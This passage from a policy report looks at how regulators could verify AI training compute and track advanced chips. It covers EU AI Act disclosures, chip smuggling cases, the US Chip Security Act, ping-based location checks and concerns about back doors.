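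The United States had a basic scheme of this kind under a 2023 executive order, since revoked. The order required American cloud providers to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models and to report the training to the Commerce Department. It also required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. The 10,000 H100s in the example have a combined peak of about 10^19 with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. That is well below the reporting level, although the cluster could cross the EU's limit in a month.

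Erben and colleagues suggest combining several sources into a map of large clusters and their owners. Some companies announce their purchases, as Meta did with 350,000 H100s, and a law could require chip sellers to disclose large transactions.

### What a European regulator could ask for

The AI Act already obliges developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources they used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and to provide this on request. For a model that will cross the threshold, Erben and colleagues recommend that the developer's notification include:

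- the cluster for each phase of training, with the number and specifications of the chips
- the utilization it expects, based on smaller experiments, and the number format
- its method of estimating compute, with assumptions such as the size of the data set and the rate of hardware failures
- the shortest and longest duration it is planning for
- a timeline with milestones and an expected end date

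The developer would have all this shortly before training began. Together, the items cover every factor in the hardware formula, but none identifies an individual chip. The regulator would receive "10,000 H100s" as a typed figure, with no serial numbers or signatures to support it.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing hardware-based and model-based estimates can't detect fraud. The two can differ by a factor of two for innocent reasons, and the paper's example of an implausible gap is more than tenfold. A developer that left out 5,000 of its 15,000 chips would understate its hardware-based estimate by a factor of only 1.5. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

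A regulator could instead get the chip count from the cloud operator, but its legal authority may not extend to operators abroad. About 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues write that the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or reach agreements with other governments, above all the United States. Similar limits apply to chip sellers, most of which are also outside the EU. Erben and colleagues also suggest a voluntary arrangement in which a developer asks its operator for usage data and submits the data as proof of compliance, though the operator could refuse. An honest developer would benefit, and regulators might learn something from seeing which developers never used the arrangement.

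### What labels and paperwork missed

American lawmakers have focused more on where chips are than on how much training they do, largely because of smuggling. Under the process CNAS described in 2024, exporters check buyers against the Entity List, an official blacklist of organizations. Someone can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators can take years to expose one.

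CNAS describes a smuggler who reportedly used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The chips stayed in a nearby data center long enough to satisfy inspectors, then went to China. As with the Blackwell chips that DeepSeek reportedly obtained, the hardware was genuine, so a signed identity would have made no difference on the day of the inspection. Repeated checks might have shown that the chips had stopped responding, and a register of true owners might have raised questions about the buyer.

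The US Justice Department described a different method in December 2025. Prosecutors said that smugglers obtained H100s and H200s through intermediaries, and that people in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious brand. The shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

An electronic identity could have helped in that case, because relabeling a card doesn't change the data inside it. Even the unsigned record in a card's EEPROM would normally still contain Nvidia's name, and a signed response from the GPU would be much harder to fake. But a customs officer would first need a reason to doubt the papers, and would then have to open the box, connect the card to power and read the record.

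Another case was still open in December 2026. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert sensitive AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The company has denied wrongdoing. Invoices and factory records cannot settle this kind of accusation, because it concerns what happened to hardware after a known customer bought it.

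### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in May 2025, is meant to make such diversion easier to detect. One of its sponsors is Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. Before the bill was introduced, Foster told Reuters that Nvidia's products already contained much of the technology for tracking chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. According to S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), Foster's plan involves cryptographic challenges that confirm which chips are present in a data center. These challenges would directly use the device keys that a signed identity requires.

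The bill has since become less specific. In August 2025, the text before the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) required a chip to have a security mechanism that "permits location verification" before it could be exported. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations (formal statements by a company, not signed reports from a chip) and location trackers among the possible mechanisms. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could carry out the law without requiring any chip to prove its identity.

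The March version has two larger gaps for someone trying to verify a training run. It concerns where a chip is, and requires no record of the hours it has run or the operations it has performed. Its main requirement also applies only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not cover a developer that trained its model in Texas on H100s that had never left the United States.

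A less prominent provision would require companies that produce, sell or transfer advanced AI chips to give the Commerce Department information on request, even if they didn't need an export license. With production and sales figures from every manufacturer, officials could start compiling the independent list that an inspector needs. The Congressional Budget Office expects companies to have this information readily available. It estimates the government's costs at $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten additional employees.

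The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other measures on chip exports to the annual defense authorization bill. Beijing denounced the move, which Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called a new escalation in the technology rivalry between the United States and China. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures in early December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By December 9 all three were in the House's final version of the defense bill. Congress had not yet passed them, but The Business Times reported that it was on track to do so within days.

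### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that when the technical safeguards were discussed in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

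This is the recollection of one lawmaker, Foster, who added that Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. The two statements are partly compatible, since engineers may be able to build a tracking system that nobody has yet tested across millions of chips. Supporters of the Act point to prototypes that already run on H100s. They also object to the demand for proof at global scale, because nobody can provide it before a global deployment.

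Other critics think the Act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can arrange for the right chips to be there. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also considers the deadlines too long. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the main requirement. The department could fix both problems without new legislation by scheduling inspections at random and acting before the deadline.

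### Timing a chip's reply

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the most detailed assessment of the options. It compares methods on whether their results can be verified, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily they can be repeated. It rates a system based on "pings" above other electronic methods of locating chips, inventory software, video inspections, and inspections in which owners mail chips in.

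In a ping-based system, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometers there and back:

maximum distance = 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometers

If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. The chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away, and it is probably much closer because real networks are slower than light in a vacuum. A slow reply is harder to interpret, since it could come from a distant chip or a congested network.

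The timing applies to whatever device sent the reply, so linking it to a particular H100 requires that chip to sign the reply with its own key. Location checks therefore need the same signed identity as checks on chip type. A government that required location checks would help put in place some of the equipment that a compute verifier wants.

CSET concludes that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by making smuggling more expensive and producing leads for inspectors to follow up in person. It expects pings to be more cost-effective than inspections alone, especially as the number of chips grows. But it also finds significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention.

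CSET's advice on record keeping comes close to proposing a register. It says a single entity should know where each chip is supposed to be and remain responsible for checking it, even after the chip changes owners. This entity could be BIS (the export-control bureau), the chip designer or a trusted third party. Without central responsibility, every resale would be a chance to lose track of a chip. CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It recommends letting companies try different methods at first, after which BIS could require the ones that worked best or continue to let companies choose.

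Such a list would contain at least an identifier and an intended location for every chip it covered. A regulator with access could count the chips meant to be in a given data center and compare the total with the developer's declaration.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor how their chips perform across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the software could also show which country the chips were in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

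Bot Mutiny reports that when MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia the same question in October 2026, the company didn't answer directly. Its statement said that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion" of controlled products, compared with the computing power China already had. CSET considers it indisputable that smugglers are diverting chips to China and other unauthorized countries, but says nobody knows the exact volume. Nvidia may be right about the proportion, but that is hard to confirm without knowing how many chips are diverted.

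Fleet Intelligence helps owners look after their machines. Outsiders see the results only if the owner shares them, and a smuggler has no reason to use it. Still, it weakens the argument that chips can't report their location. A customer that uses it for maintenance may already be collecting some of the performance data a verifier would need to estimate utilization.

### Privacy, dependence and remote control

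Much of the resistance to these records comes from what else they might reveal or allow. A register of owners and rentals would show competitors how many chips a company had and when it was preparing for a large training run. The OHGOOD proposal would still make its register public by default, on the grounds that openness makes dangerous uses harder to hide and builds trust. It also describes narrower options, such as limiting access to governments or approved researchers. A regulator could do its job under either option, so the case for full publication seems weaker than the case for the register itself.

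A ping reveals much less. CNAS points out that it can confirm a chip is outside a prohibited country without giving the chip's precise location or any information about its work. Cloud operators' records are more sensitive because they can show when a customer trained a model and roughly how large the run was. Erben and colleagues argue that operators could verify usage without seeing proprietary information, but some developers would consider a run's size and timing proprietary.

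Another worry is dependence on the manufacturer. If Nvidia certified each chip's identity, published the expected firmware measurements and ran the location servers, a regulator could hardly check one of Nvidia's statements without relying on another. CSET's third party would take over the servers, but Nvidia would still control the keys and firmware. That division might satisfy American officials, but a foreign government might not trust a third party certified by BIS.

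Foreign buyers also fear that if a chip can report to its maker, the maker could control it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" security risks in the H20, the company's chip for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

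CNAS agrees that the fear has a basis in history, because the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip had a back door that gave officials access to private data. CNAS contrasts it with the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones, which lets only legitimate software run while protecting the owner's privacy. In its view, a well-designed mechanism needs neither secret monitoring nor a back door. Buyers might benefit, because a government that could verify where chips were and how people used them would have less reason to ban exports outright. In October 2023 BIS asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of dangerous models, and said that chips with such features might be exempt from some controls.

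A location check doesn't require the power to switch a chip off, and neither does the March version of the Act. Still, foreign buyers have reason to wonder what later laws would require. Foster's original plan would have prevented unlicensed chips from starting up. In the November interview, Foster announced a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a license check before the chip could connect.

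What CNAS calls offline licensing would produce the record of use that the other schemes lack. A chip is licensed for a certain amount of work, counts its operations as it runs, and slows down or stops when it has used up the license. A verifier of training compute would need only the count, not the shutoff, and foreign buyers would have less to fear from a chip that only reported its total.
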